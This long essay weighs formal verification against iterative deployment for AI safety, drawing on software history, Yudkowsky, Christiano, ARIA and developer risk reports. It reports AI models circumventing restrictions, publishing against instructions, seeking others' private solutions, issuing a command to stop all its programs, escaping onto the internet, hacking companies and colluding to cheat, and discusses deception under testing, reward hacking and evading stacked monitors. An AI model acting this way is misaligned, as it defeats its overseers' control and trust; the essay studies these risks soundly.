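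Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant. The world model gives the temperatures each valve setting might produce, and the specification allows at most a one in a million chance per year of exceeding 200 degrees. The AI proposes a setting together with a proof that it stays within this limit. If the proof fails, a simpler backup controller takes over. Checking the proof doesn't require understanding the AI's weights, just as checking a proof in Lean doesn't require knowing who found it.

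The main alternative is testing, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider too weak for dangerous systems. They point out that OpenAI and its partners evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong.

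Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a similar argument using the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to show that certain bugs could not make the rover's onboard software fail, but they had proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

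Some of Dickson's other examples are less fair. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had suggested DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dickson replies that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a simulation of the whole human body, with its 36 trillion cells, while the best simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. That is a good argument against a proof that no output could ever harm anyone, but it has much less force against a machine that only has to refuse a fixed list of known sequences. In either case, as Dickson also points out, a customer who receives a proof about a machine can't easily tell whether their machine is the one the proof describes, and somebody who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell at all.

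Ammann, who helped write the original proposal, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model has to be sound, meaning that it contains no false statements, but it doesn't have to be exact. The statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. The guarantee can also be a limit on a probability, such as a 1% chance of overheating, so critics who demand certainty are objecting to a stronger claim than the proposal makes. Nor does the guarantee have to cover a long period. If a backup controller can always bring the plant back to safety from certain states, the verifier only has to show that the AI's next few steps will keep the plant within those states. Monitors can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to the backup when they differ.

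Monitors seem necessary even with a real guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitors are how engineers find out that the model is mistaken. One commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argued the opposite. Another raised a harder problem, which is how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology. A model that allowed for everything people might do after reading a message would probably include some disasters. The verifier would then reject every message, much as the range of −1 to 1 was true but too wide to prove anything. So the proposal looks plausible for chemical plants and power grids, where engineers already have decent models, but much less so for a system that talks to people.

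### Securing the infrastructure first

In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro argues that engineers can design new software and machines to be provably safe, as the seL4 team did with its kernel. He says critics wrongly assume that engineers would have to verify arbitrary software and machines. He would start with the infrastructure that a hostile AI might attack, including software, cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on. An untrusted AI could still contribute designs if it supplied proofs for a trusted program to check.

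The software record supports this plan better than it supports proofs about the AI itself. On the Boeing helicopter, seL4 confined software that the designers assumed to be hostile, and nobody had to specify what that software should do. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. Verified isolation might have helped, as long as the proof also covered the configuration, where the mistake was.

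Infrastructure proofs also have limits. An engineer can prove that a database server resists a certain class of attacks, but it's far harder to prove that an AI's program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server, because the proof would need a model of that server. An AI could also do harm by persuading people, which no verified server would prevent. Omohundro himself expects a difficult period in which older systems remain vulnerable.

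Ammann's program, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed with £59 million, has moved in the same direction. The original plan of 2024 aimed for international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely agreement less likely and concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialized AI models but moved the money to open-source proof tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explains that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the required skills.

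The program now starts with cybersecurity. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a call for proposals, open until July 2026, that invited some teams to build verified components and others to attack them. ARIA also canceled a planned call for applications in physical industries, partly because the original plan's assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available had turned out to be wrong. The program ends in late 2027. It may well produce useful tools, but it no longer depends on the world adopting gatekeepers.

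### Testing methods from chip design

Chip designers often can't prove a whole design correct, so they prove smaller parts and test the rest with random simulations. Yoav Hollander, who helped invent coverage-driven verification, the standard method for this, thinks AI developers should borrow it. Engineers list the features that can vary between situations, generate random tests, check the system's behavior in each test, and record which combinations of features they have covered.

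A record of which cases have been tested matters because random tests leave gaps. Suppose a medical AI must handle 10 age groups, 50 complaints and 20 existing medications, which makes 10,000 combinations. If engineers run 10,000 random tests, about 3,700 combinations will remain untested because many tests repeat earlier ones. A coverage map shows which combinations were missed, so the engineers can test those next.

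Hollander expects the method to find mistakes in specifications as well as in behavior. He describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a wheelchair user from leaving a crosswalk. It broke no rule, because nobody had thought to write one about the danger of a robot doing nothing. In his experience, gaps like this ruin more projects and kill more people than ordinary implementation bugs. A coverage map can't list a feature nobody has thought of, but varied tests may produce it by chance, and a person who sees the result can add the missing rule.

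Hollander is chief technology officer of Foretellix, which applies such methods to self-driving cars, so he has a commercial interest in them. He is much less confident that they would work on an AI that deceives its testers. When engineers stop finding new bugs in a car, either the remaining risk is small or their tests have stopped covering new situations. With a very capable AI, a third possibility is that it has learned to behave well whenever it is being tested. Hollander suggests testing saved copies from earlier in training, since a model probably learns to deceive gradually and should be easier to catch before it gets good at it. Chip design offers no experience with this problem, because a chip doesn't behave differently when it detects a test unless somebody has built it to.

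## The argument that alignment must be solved before deployment

An AI that behaves well only while people are testing it would defeat any method that waits for failures and then repairs them. Problems like this are why Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks developers have to solve alignment before they run a dangerous system. He set out his case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as people can. The core of the argument has four steps:

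1. Above some level of capability, an AI that isn't aligned can kill everyone, so nobody can learn from the failure and try again.
2. Some alignment problems will appear for the first time at that level.
3. Solutions that worked on weaker systems may not work there.
4. Developers therefore need a method that works on the first critical try.

Yudkowsky's examples of a dangerous level of capability include an AI that can design microscopic machines and pay somebody over the internet to assemble them, and an AI that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. In his view, developers can't avoid the problem by building only weak systems, because several other projects will reach the dangerous level about two years after the first one does.

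Yudkowsky's main example of a late problem is deception. An AI gains from pretending to be aligned only if it understands that its developers would otherwise change it, and it has to be capable enough to fool them. He guesses that deception appears about as early as the average alignment problem of a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people. If so, around half of those problems will appear even later. He offers no data for this guess.

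Researchers can try to provoke such problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this helps if they predict the right problems, produce them in a realistic form and find solutions that still hold for the stronger system, but he doubts they will do all three. He also expects sudden gains in capability to break several safeguards at once, as he thinks happened in human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave many descendants, and for tens of thousands of years their behavior more or less served that end. Then technology advanced quickly, and people used it to make contraceptives. A single case is weak evidence about neural networks, which learn by a different process. Yudkowsky answers that human evolution is the only known case in which an optimization process produced general intelligence.

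### How much Yudkowsky asks for

The standard in this argument is lower than perfection. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he is not asking for "provable" alignment or certainty, and would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also agrees that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems.

Yudkowsky does think the problem can be solved. He guesses that people with a textbook from 100 years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the situation to the early decades of neural networks, when most researchers passed each neuron's output through a complicated curve that worked badly in networks with many layers. The simpler function max(x, 0) works far better, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it. He expects the first attempt at aligning a dangerous AI to rely on ideas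 as clumsy as that curve.

Even a 50% chance of success can be hard to reach. Suppose 10 new problems appear at the dangerous level, and the developers' method has a 90% chance of handling each one. If the outcomes are independent, the method has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of handling all 10. To reach 50%, it needs about a 93% chance on each problem. But if one good theory would solve either all 10 problems or none of them, the overall chance is 90%. The overall chance therefore depends on whether alignment is one problem or many, which nobody knows.

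Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, they argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods anything like today's. The argument doesn't depend on competition between companies. MIRI (2025) considered a single project under tight international control, with all other development banned, and still thought everyone's death was by far the most likely outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore propose that people stop building such systems until they understand them far better.

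Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and found its conclusion less settled than its title suggests. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case can't be tested. They are partly right, because a reader who dismisses every good result on the grounds that the system was still weak can never be proved wrong. But parts of the argument can be tested now. For example, researchers can check whether a fix that worked on one generation of models still works on the next, and whether new kinds of failure keep appearing as models improve.

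### What MIRI wanted from proofs

MIRI took an early interest in formal verification but was cautious about what verification could achieve. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, explained the limits in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). One of his examples was an encryption method that Michael Rabin published in 1979, with a proof that breaking it is as hard as factoring a large number that is the product of two secret primes.

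To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. If n = 77, the message 10 becomes 23, because 100 − 77 = 23. To decrypt 23, the owner of the primes looks for the four numbers below 77 whose squares leave the remainder 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67.

Ron Rivest, another cryptographer, soon pointed out that an attacker who can trick the owner into decrypting a chosen number can find the secret primes. Suppose the attacker picks 10, encrypts it as 23, sends that to the owner and gets back 45. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the attacker now knows that the primes are 7 and 11. (The answers 10 and 67 reveal nothing, and the attacker has to try again.) Rabin's proof was correct, and it explains why the attack works. It shows that anyone who can decrypt can also factor n, and here the owner was decrypting for the attacker.

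Muehlhauser added that proofs themselves can be wrong. One digital signature method had a four-page security proof containing an error that others found two years later. The same limits apply to AI, he wrote, and the specification seems much harder to get right because saying what "friendly" means takes a good deal of philosophy. He concluded, "If we prove it correct, it might work", and said that an AI without a proof definitely would not.

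One reason to insist on a proof, even one that guarantees so little, comes from a comment Yudkowsky wrote in 2005 about an AI that rewrites its own code. Suppose it does so 1,000 times, and each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving its goals. The chance that the goals survive all 1,000 rewrites is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the AI proves each rewrite correct, the separate risks disappear, because a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten steps if the logic is consistent. The rewrites still share the risk that the specification or the checker is wrong. The 2026 bug in Lean's kernel showed that this risk is real, and an AI that searches widely for acceptable rewrites might well find such a bug.

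In 2014 MIRI published an interview with Gerwin Klein, who had led the seL4 proof. Klein advised engineers to plan for verification from the start, because they can do little about a serious problem they discover after everything else is finished. He also recommended building the important property into the architecture. For example, if no part of a system may tamper with a log file, engineers could prove this separately for every component that writes files. Or they could put a small filter in front of the file system that blocks tampering with the log, and verify only the filter. Proving that the seL4 kernel protects data from unauthorized changes later took the group a twentieth of the effort of the original code proof, because they could work from the specification, which is simpler than the code.

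Klein was much less hopeful about machines that reason for themselves. If a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, he said, nobody can verify that it's safe, and people would have to deal with it more like a person than a machine. In 2014, he thought such systems were closer to science fiction than reality.

Another proposal was to train people through programming. Its supporters argued that building safe AI requires an unusual ability to get things right the first time, and that people could practice this on software, where challenges are easy to find and success is easy to judge. Critics replied that the hard part of alignment is working out what to specify, which writing bug-free programs wouldn't teach. But in the SHOLIS project, writing proofs led the engineers to notice requirements that were wrong, which suggests that this kind of work teaches some of that skill.

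MIRI's position had changed by 2022. *AGI Ruin* no longer makes proof a condition, and Yudkowsky writes that he doesn't care which method developers use so long as they have good reason to expect survivors. Evidence against relying on proofs therefore counts against MIRI's earlier remedy, but not directly against the argument that alignment must work on the first critical try.

### A missile defense that nobody could rehearse

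Long before this, engineers had argued about systems that had to work the first time. In March 1983, President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, needed software that could detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, joined the program's panel on computing. He resigned in June 1985 and explained in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) why he thought nobody could ever trust such software.

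His main reason was that engineers could not test the system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war. Even a small change to a military aircraft's software required extensive ground and flight tests, and bugs still showed up in battle. Programmers fixed those bugs in the field. The Navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and programmers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A war fought by the missile defense would last 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for such repairs.

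The programmers would also have to make assumptions about the enemy's missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change both on the day of the attack. No one could predict which of the system's own sensors, weapons and computers would still be working. Parnas knew of software that copes well with failed components, but only under certain conditions, none of which would hold in a nuclear attack: engineers can predict the failures from experience, the failures are rare and independent, the system has spare capacity, and it can miss a deadline without lasting harm.

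Parnas also considered whether a proof could take the place of testing. Some of his objections have aged better than others.

| Parnas's objection to proof in 1985 | The record since then |
|---|---|
| The programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long | The seL4 proof covered 7,500 lines of C by 2009 |
| Large proofs are unreliable if only their author reads them | Software checks the steps, as it did for the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
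| There are no techniques for proving that a program works despite unknown hardware failures | IronFleet and Verdi have proofs that allow for crashed servers, but only for the failures in their models |
| Nobody has a specification for the missile defense that people could trust | Better proof tools have not solved this |

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed with Parnas. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. The growth of proofs since then supports him, but his reply doesn't address the missing specification. In *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985), Lin agreed with Parnas that reliable software for that purpose might be impossible.

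The program's own expert panel, the Eastport Study Group (1986), was more optimistic and concluded that suitable computers and software were within reach. It wanted to divide the defense into loosely connected parts that could operate mostly on their own, so that engineers could build and test them separately. This approach, which resembles Klein's advice about architecture, dealt well with the problem of size. It would have helped less if the enemy did something new, because every part could rest on the same wrong assumption about decoys. The United States never built the defense Reagan had described, so nobody found out who was right.

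Parnas concluded that engineers would never have good reason to trust the missile defense system, however they built it, not that they should prove it correct before deploying it. Yudkowsky and Soares reached a similar conclusion about superintelligence in 2025. Parnas's recommendation was easier to carry out, though, because one government could decide not to rely on a missile defense, while stopping work on superintelligence would take the agreement of many companies and governments.

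### Programs that hold money

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and can hold money. Transactions are usually final and the code is often hard to change, so one error can cost users all the money in a contract within minutes. In March 2023, an attacker took about $197 million from Euler, a lending contract that several security firms had audited.

Euler's borrowers had to keep deposits worth more than their debts. The functions for withdrawing and transferring money checked this rule afterwards. In 2022 the developers added a function that let users donate part of their deposit to Euler's reserves, and it had no such check. With invented numbers, the attack worked like this:

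1. The attacker's first account has deposits of 110 and debts of 100, so the attacker's own stake is 10.
2. The account donates 30, which leaves deposits of 80 against debts of 100.
3. Euler now lets anyone take over the failing account's deposits at a discount of up to 20%. The attacker's second account takes the 80 in deposits along with only 64 of the debt.
4. The second account is ahead by 16, which is 6 more than the original stake. The remaining debt of 36 stays in the first account, and nobody will ever repay it.

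A proof could have caught this if someone had specified that no operation may leave a sound account with more debt than deposits, and had rechecked that rule for each new function. A proof of the earlier version would not have covered the donation function. As with Ariane 5, people had reason to trust the original design but didn't repeat the whole analysis after conditions changed.

Even so, Euler got a second try. The attacker returned most of the money within weeks, and the developers later released a rebuilt version. Even if the lenders had never recovered their money, other programmers could have learned from the loss, whereas the failure Yudkowsky describes would leave nobody to learn from it.

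### Testing the steps on the software record

The history of software doesn't show whether an unaligned AI could kill everyone, because that depends on what the AI could do and how well people could resist it. The history is more useful for judging the argument's other steps, which concern how engineers find and correct mistakes.

Software history gives clear examples of problems that appear only above a threshold. The binary-search bug, for instance, stayed hidden until lists grew to about a billion entries. But the threshold was predictable. Anyone in the 1980s who asked how large the sum of two positions can get could have found the bug, even without a computer that could hold such a list. So a problem that first appears at a large scale can still be discovered at a smaller one if people know which quantity to examine, but nobody has a list of the quantities that matter for AI systems.

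Some evidence also comes from AI itself. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet in the spring and summer of 2026, broke into other companies' systems and worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The three see this as a step toward the disaster they predicted. But this worrying kind of behavior also appeared while people could still survive it, investigate it and respond. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects many of the important failures to show up this way. In 2022 Yudkowsky had allowed for early versions of such problems, but he doubted that training against them would still work on an AI that could defeat its creators. Incidents with weaker agents can't settle whether it would.

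Software solutions have varied greatly in how well they carry over to new conditions. The first repair of Wi-Fi encryption lasted only about a year, which fits Yudkowsky's warning that a problem may return after the first patch. The later repair came with a proof, which is a better reason to expect it to last. The designers of TLS 1.3 successfully applied lessons from attacks on earlier versions, although they missed the Selfie attack. Such lessons seem to carry over best when people understand why the old system failed, but developers rarely have that kind of understanding of a neural network.

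Even the best advance method may not be good enough. In his interview with MIRI, Klein cited the computer scientist John Rushby's distinction between the chance that a system is correct, which verification raises, and uncertainty in the world around the system, which verification doesn't reduce. Similar reasoning applies to specifications. If a program has a 50% chance of containing no fatal coding error, and its specification independently has an 80% chance of containing no fatal gap, the system has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance of being safe. A perfect proof of the code raises this to 80%. But if the specification has only a 20% chance of being good enough, the same proof raises the probability of safety from 10% to 20%, which is still far below the 50% Yudkowsky would accept.

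Work done in advance can also improve specifications, as it did for SHOLIS and TLS 1.3. But the SHOLIS team discovered many gaps in its requirements only when it ran the complete system before delivery. Engineers can't run that kind of check on an AI if a failed test would kill everyone. They can test a weaker AI instead, but then they depend on the lessons also applying to the stronger one.

Careful people who tried to get verified software right in advance still missed requirements. That record strengthens Yudkowsky's worry, but it also weakens the hope of answering it with a finished solution. A developer who says "we have solved alignment and may now proceed" would be claiming to have thought of everything that matters, which is the kind of claim that has most often failed. Refusing to build the system doesn't depend on such a claim, but it only works if everyone else refuses too.

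### Why the risk was low in 2026

Developers of current AI systems already have to judge whether their models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from misalignment in its models is low. Three researchers at the evaluation group METR reviewed that argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

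This kind of safety doesn't last as models improve. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and a misaligned model of its strength has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is then 1 in 10,000. If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned but, if misaligned, has a 1 in 2 chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 5%, which is 500 times higher even though alignment has not become any worse. A good safety record with weak models is therefore little evidence that anyone has solved alignment.

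The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also given limited capability as part of the reason for a low rating, in that case for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. By November 2026 this reason was getting weaker. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed a threshold meant to give early warning.

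Anthropic's argument that its models have no severe hidden misalignment relies partly on its experience with earlier models and with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to produce misalignment. The lessons from both must still apply to its current models. Anthropic acknowledges that the relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. These are close to Yudkowsky's reasons for distrusting evidence from weaker systems, though Anthropic gives them much less weight.

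Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the OpenAI incidents, thinks it is difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI research might suddenly speed itself up. A software auditor can at least ask which theorem a team proved and recheck the proof, whereas Cotra finds most companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can judge it.

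## The argument that alignment needs repeated trial and correction

Supporters of iterative deployment agree that tests before release miss things. They conclude that developers should release AI systems in small steps and learn from each one. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can list in advance everything an AI system has to get right.
2. Using a system reveals requirements that people overlooked.
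3. The failures at each step are visible, and people can survive them and repair the system.
4. The repairs still help when developers build the next, more capable system.

If all this is true, developers who wait for a complete solution will wait forever, because they never see what they overlooked. The software record suggests that nobody can list everything in advance. The SHOLIS team, for example, discovered many missing requirements only when it ran the complete system.

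### OpenAI's case for learning from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, is a prominent statement of this position. OpenAI used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers could then practice for that moment only by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. The company now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last, and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because people can learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one.

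OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training methods. If a model's risks become unacceptable, the company might test it in a controlled setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model has developed.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a lot from their predecessors. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz adds that a jump in capability could both stop safety measures from working and make their failure more dangerous.

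The sharpest dispute was about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI now cites it as an example of outsized caution. Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and later left the company, objected that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, as iterative deployment recommends. According to Nolan, Brundage liked most of the statement but feared that it shifted the burden of proof, so that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless people with concerns had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

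Brundage has a point, because caution often looks silly afterwards even when it was right. Suppose each of 20 models has a 5% chance of enabling serious misuse. A developer who holds back all 20 will be needlessly careful with about 19 of them, but may still have made the right choice if the other one would have done enough harm. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the purpose of a gradual release is to find out whether a model is harmless while the company can still turn it off. A company can no longer turn a model off after publishing its weights.

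Mowshowitz nevertheless supports iterative deployment for current models, provided that developers take proper precautions and also use it to work out when to stop. He suspects that companies favor it mainly for business reasons, and that these only happen to coincide with the safety argument for now.

### What people can learn before the first critical try

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that alignment must work on the first critical try. He rejects the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and he thinks Yudkowsky conflates the two claims.

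The Ariane 5 rocket had only one first flight, but a ground test would have exposed the fault, and engineers could have repeated that test as often as they liked. Christiano thinks AI researchers have similar opportunities to build small models that fail in ways resembling the failures they fear, and to measure how far their methods for looking inside models fall short.

Christiano also disputes Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden leap. He says developers train models continuously as capability rises, so they don't have to apply a method that worked on a weak system, untested, to a vastly stronger one. He also expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research in general, it will greatly speed up alignment research too. He states most of these disagreements without arguing for them, so they are more useful for seeing where an informed person differs from Yudkowsky than for deciding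 who is right.

Christiano's concessions are at least as important. He grants that people usually solve technical problems by iterating, and that repeated failure forces them to drop methods that don't work. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not feel that pressure until it is too late. For some of the biggest questions, people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

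### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, gives the most detailed recent example of trial and correction. It concerns a general-purpose model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

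OpenAI first allowed limited use of the model inside the company and monitored it. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case it had instructions to post its results only internally, but the written rules of the task, a public contest, called for public submission. The model wrongly followed the contest rules and published its results on a public website. In another case it tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself.

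OpenAI's evaluations before deployment had missed this behavior. The company says that evaluations designed for shorter tasks can miss what a persistent model does over hours or days. Many safeguards also checked one action at a time, but a series of actions that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new evaluations.
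- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session and can pause it until the user has looked.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

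This is good evidence that use can reveal failures that a serious developer's tests missed, and that a developer can respond before giving more people access. There is also some evidence that the repairs helped outside the tests. OpenAI says that when the model did better on the new evaluations, it also behaved more safely in actual use.

But the company reports on itself and gives no counts, so outsiders can't calculate how much the failure rate fell. It also decided what counted as severe. One of the missed actions it rated low was a command to stop every program the model was allowed to stop on its machine. The command did nothing because it timed out, but another assessor might have rated it higher. A single success also can't show how many failures both the tests and the monitored use missed.

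Even here, OpenAI couldn't undo everything. It quickly withdrew the public post, but other contestants had already seen the model's idea, and six later record entries credit it. This did no damage, but if the model had published something dangerous, pausing access would not have taken it back.

The case also supports internal trials much more strongly than it supports public release. Mowshowitz draws this distinction himself, and thinks developers can responsibly be more aggressive in a closed trial because they have better options when something goes wrong.

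### Faults that stay hidden

One fault in OpenAI's model was easy to see because, when the model worked around a restriction, it disclosed this both to the user and in its written reasoning. A more capable system that aimed to avoid correction would have reason to leave out such disclosures, and developers can't use trial and correction to repair faults they don't see.

Christiano answers that researchers can study this problem in advance. The later problems hardly matter unless researchers solve this one first, and once they do, they can observe and study the later ones. He also argues that training works against an AI that hides its abilities, because developers keep selecting for impressive results.

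The argument is more convincing for abilities than it would be for intentions. A model that pretends to be bad at programming loses reward on every programming task, whereas pretending to be aligned produces exactly the behavior that developers reward. Christiano similarly agrees that, above some level of capability, AIs with very different motivations would all do well in training, because doing well preserves their influence.

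People can also overlook faults that no model is hiding. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to, in effect, a shared message board. OpenAI detected this only after its models had hacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The failure was survivable, as the argument for iteration requires, but the people who could have corrected it didn't notice it for months.

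OpenAI's main protection against hidden faults is to stack several safeguards, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Suppose there are four, and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, only 1 in 10,000 gets through. But Mowshowitz argues that a model with the skills to get around one safeguard can mostly get around the others too. In the extreme case, where all four miss the same actions, 1 in 10 gets through. Proofs have the same weakness when the people who write the code and the specification forget the same requirement. Stacked safeguards are still worth having, particularly against accidents and misuse by people, but the 1 in 10,000 figure is safe to use only if someone has tested how often the safeguards fail together.

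### Repairs that treat the symptom

A visible fault can also be repaired badly. Java's maintainers gave TimSort more memory without fixing its broken rule, so sorting could still fail. The first repair of WPA2 was also inadequate.

With a trained model, it is harder to tell whether a failure has been fixed or only hidden. Developers can train a model on examples of a failure until it stops, but the model may have learned to avoid the failure only in situations like those examples. OpenAI's work on remembering instructions looks better than that because it addressed a probable cause. A stronger test would keep some of the observed failures out of both training and evaluation, then check whether the repaired model avoids those too. OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

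Christiano himself expects such repairs to help only for a while. In a November 2026 interview (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*), he discussed reward hacks, which are ways for a model to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. By Patel's summary, he thinks that fixing these and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find the rest of the solution while they speed up research. That would extend iteration to the hardest part of the problem, and AIs whose own alignment is uncertain would do much of the work.

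### When trial and correction worked for software

Iteration made much unproved software dependable, as Hoare found in 1996. But it depended on conditions that don't always hold, and several of the earlier cases show what happens when one is missing.

| Case | Did people see the fault? | Could they repair the system? | Did repairs stay ahead of the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM compiling programs wrongly | Yes, once testers compared compilers | Yes | Apparently, since errors on random programs fell to about two in a million |
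| Spacecraft that met unforeseen conditions in flight | Yes | Yes, by sending new software | Mostly |
| Ariane 5 | Only when the rocket veered off course | No | Only for later rockets |
| WPA2 | Not for more than a decade | Yes, but all over the world | Unclear, and the first repair failed |
| Flaws that AI finds in open-source programs | Yes | Yes | Not at present, since reports are outrunning patches |

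These cases are hand-picked, so they can't give a success rate. They do suggest that trial and correction works well when people notice a fault soon, the system survives it, and people can fix the fault faster than it does damage. Engineers learned a lot from Ariane 5 but still lost the rocket, so learning the lesson eventually isn't enough.

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has one advantage in correcting flaws. It can withdraw or replace the model for every user at once, whereas the WPA2 fix had to reach devices other people owned. The company loses this advantage if it publishes the weights, if someone steals them, or if the model copies itself elsewhere.

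They also have a disadvantage. A programmer who fixes a bug usually changes a few lines and can work out which other parts of the program depend on them. Further training can change a model's behavior anywhere, so a developer who repairs one fault has to test everything the model does for new ones. Even then, the developer can't be sure the repair is finished, as the seL4 team could when it repaired a proof.

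Software teams, too, could combine preparation with correction, as the designers of TLS 1.3 did. The open question for AI is how much of the learning can take place before a failure becomes too harmful.

### Less time between steps

Even a good process of correction needs time. Suppose developers take two months to find and repair a new model's faults. If a new generation arrives every six months, they can observe the repaired model for four months before the next one comes, but if a generation arrives every three months, they can observe it for only one month.

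Something like this may be happening. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress is now about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. AI may speed up the repairs too, as Christiano argued in 2022. But some of the work is watching what a model does over weeks of ordinary use, which faster research doesn't shorten.

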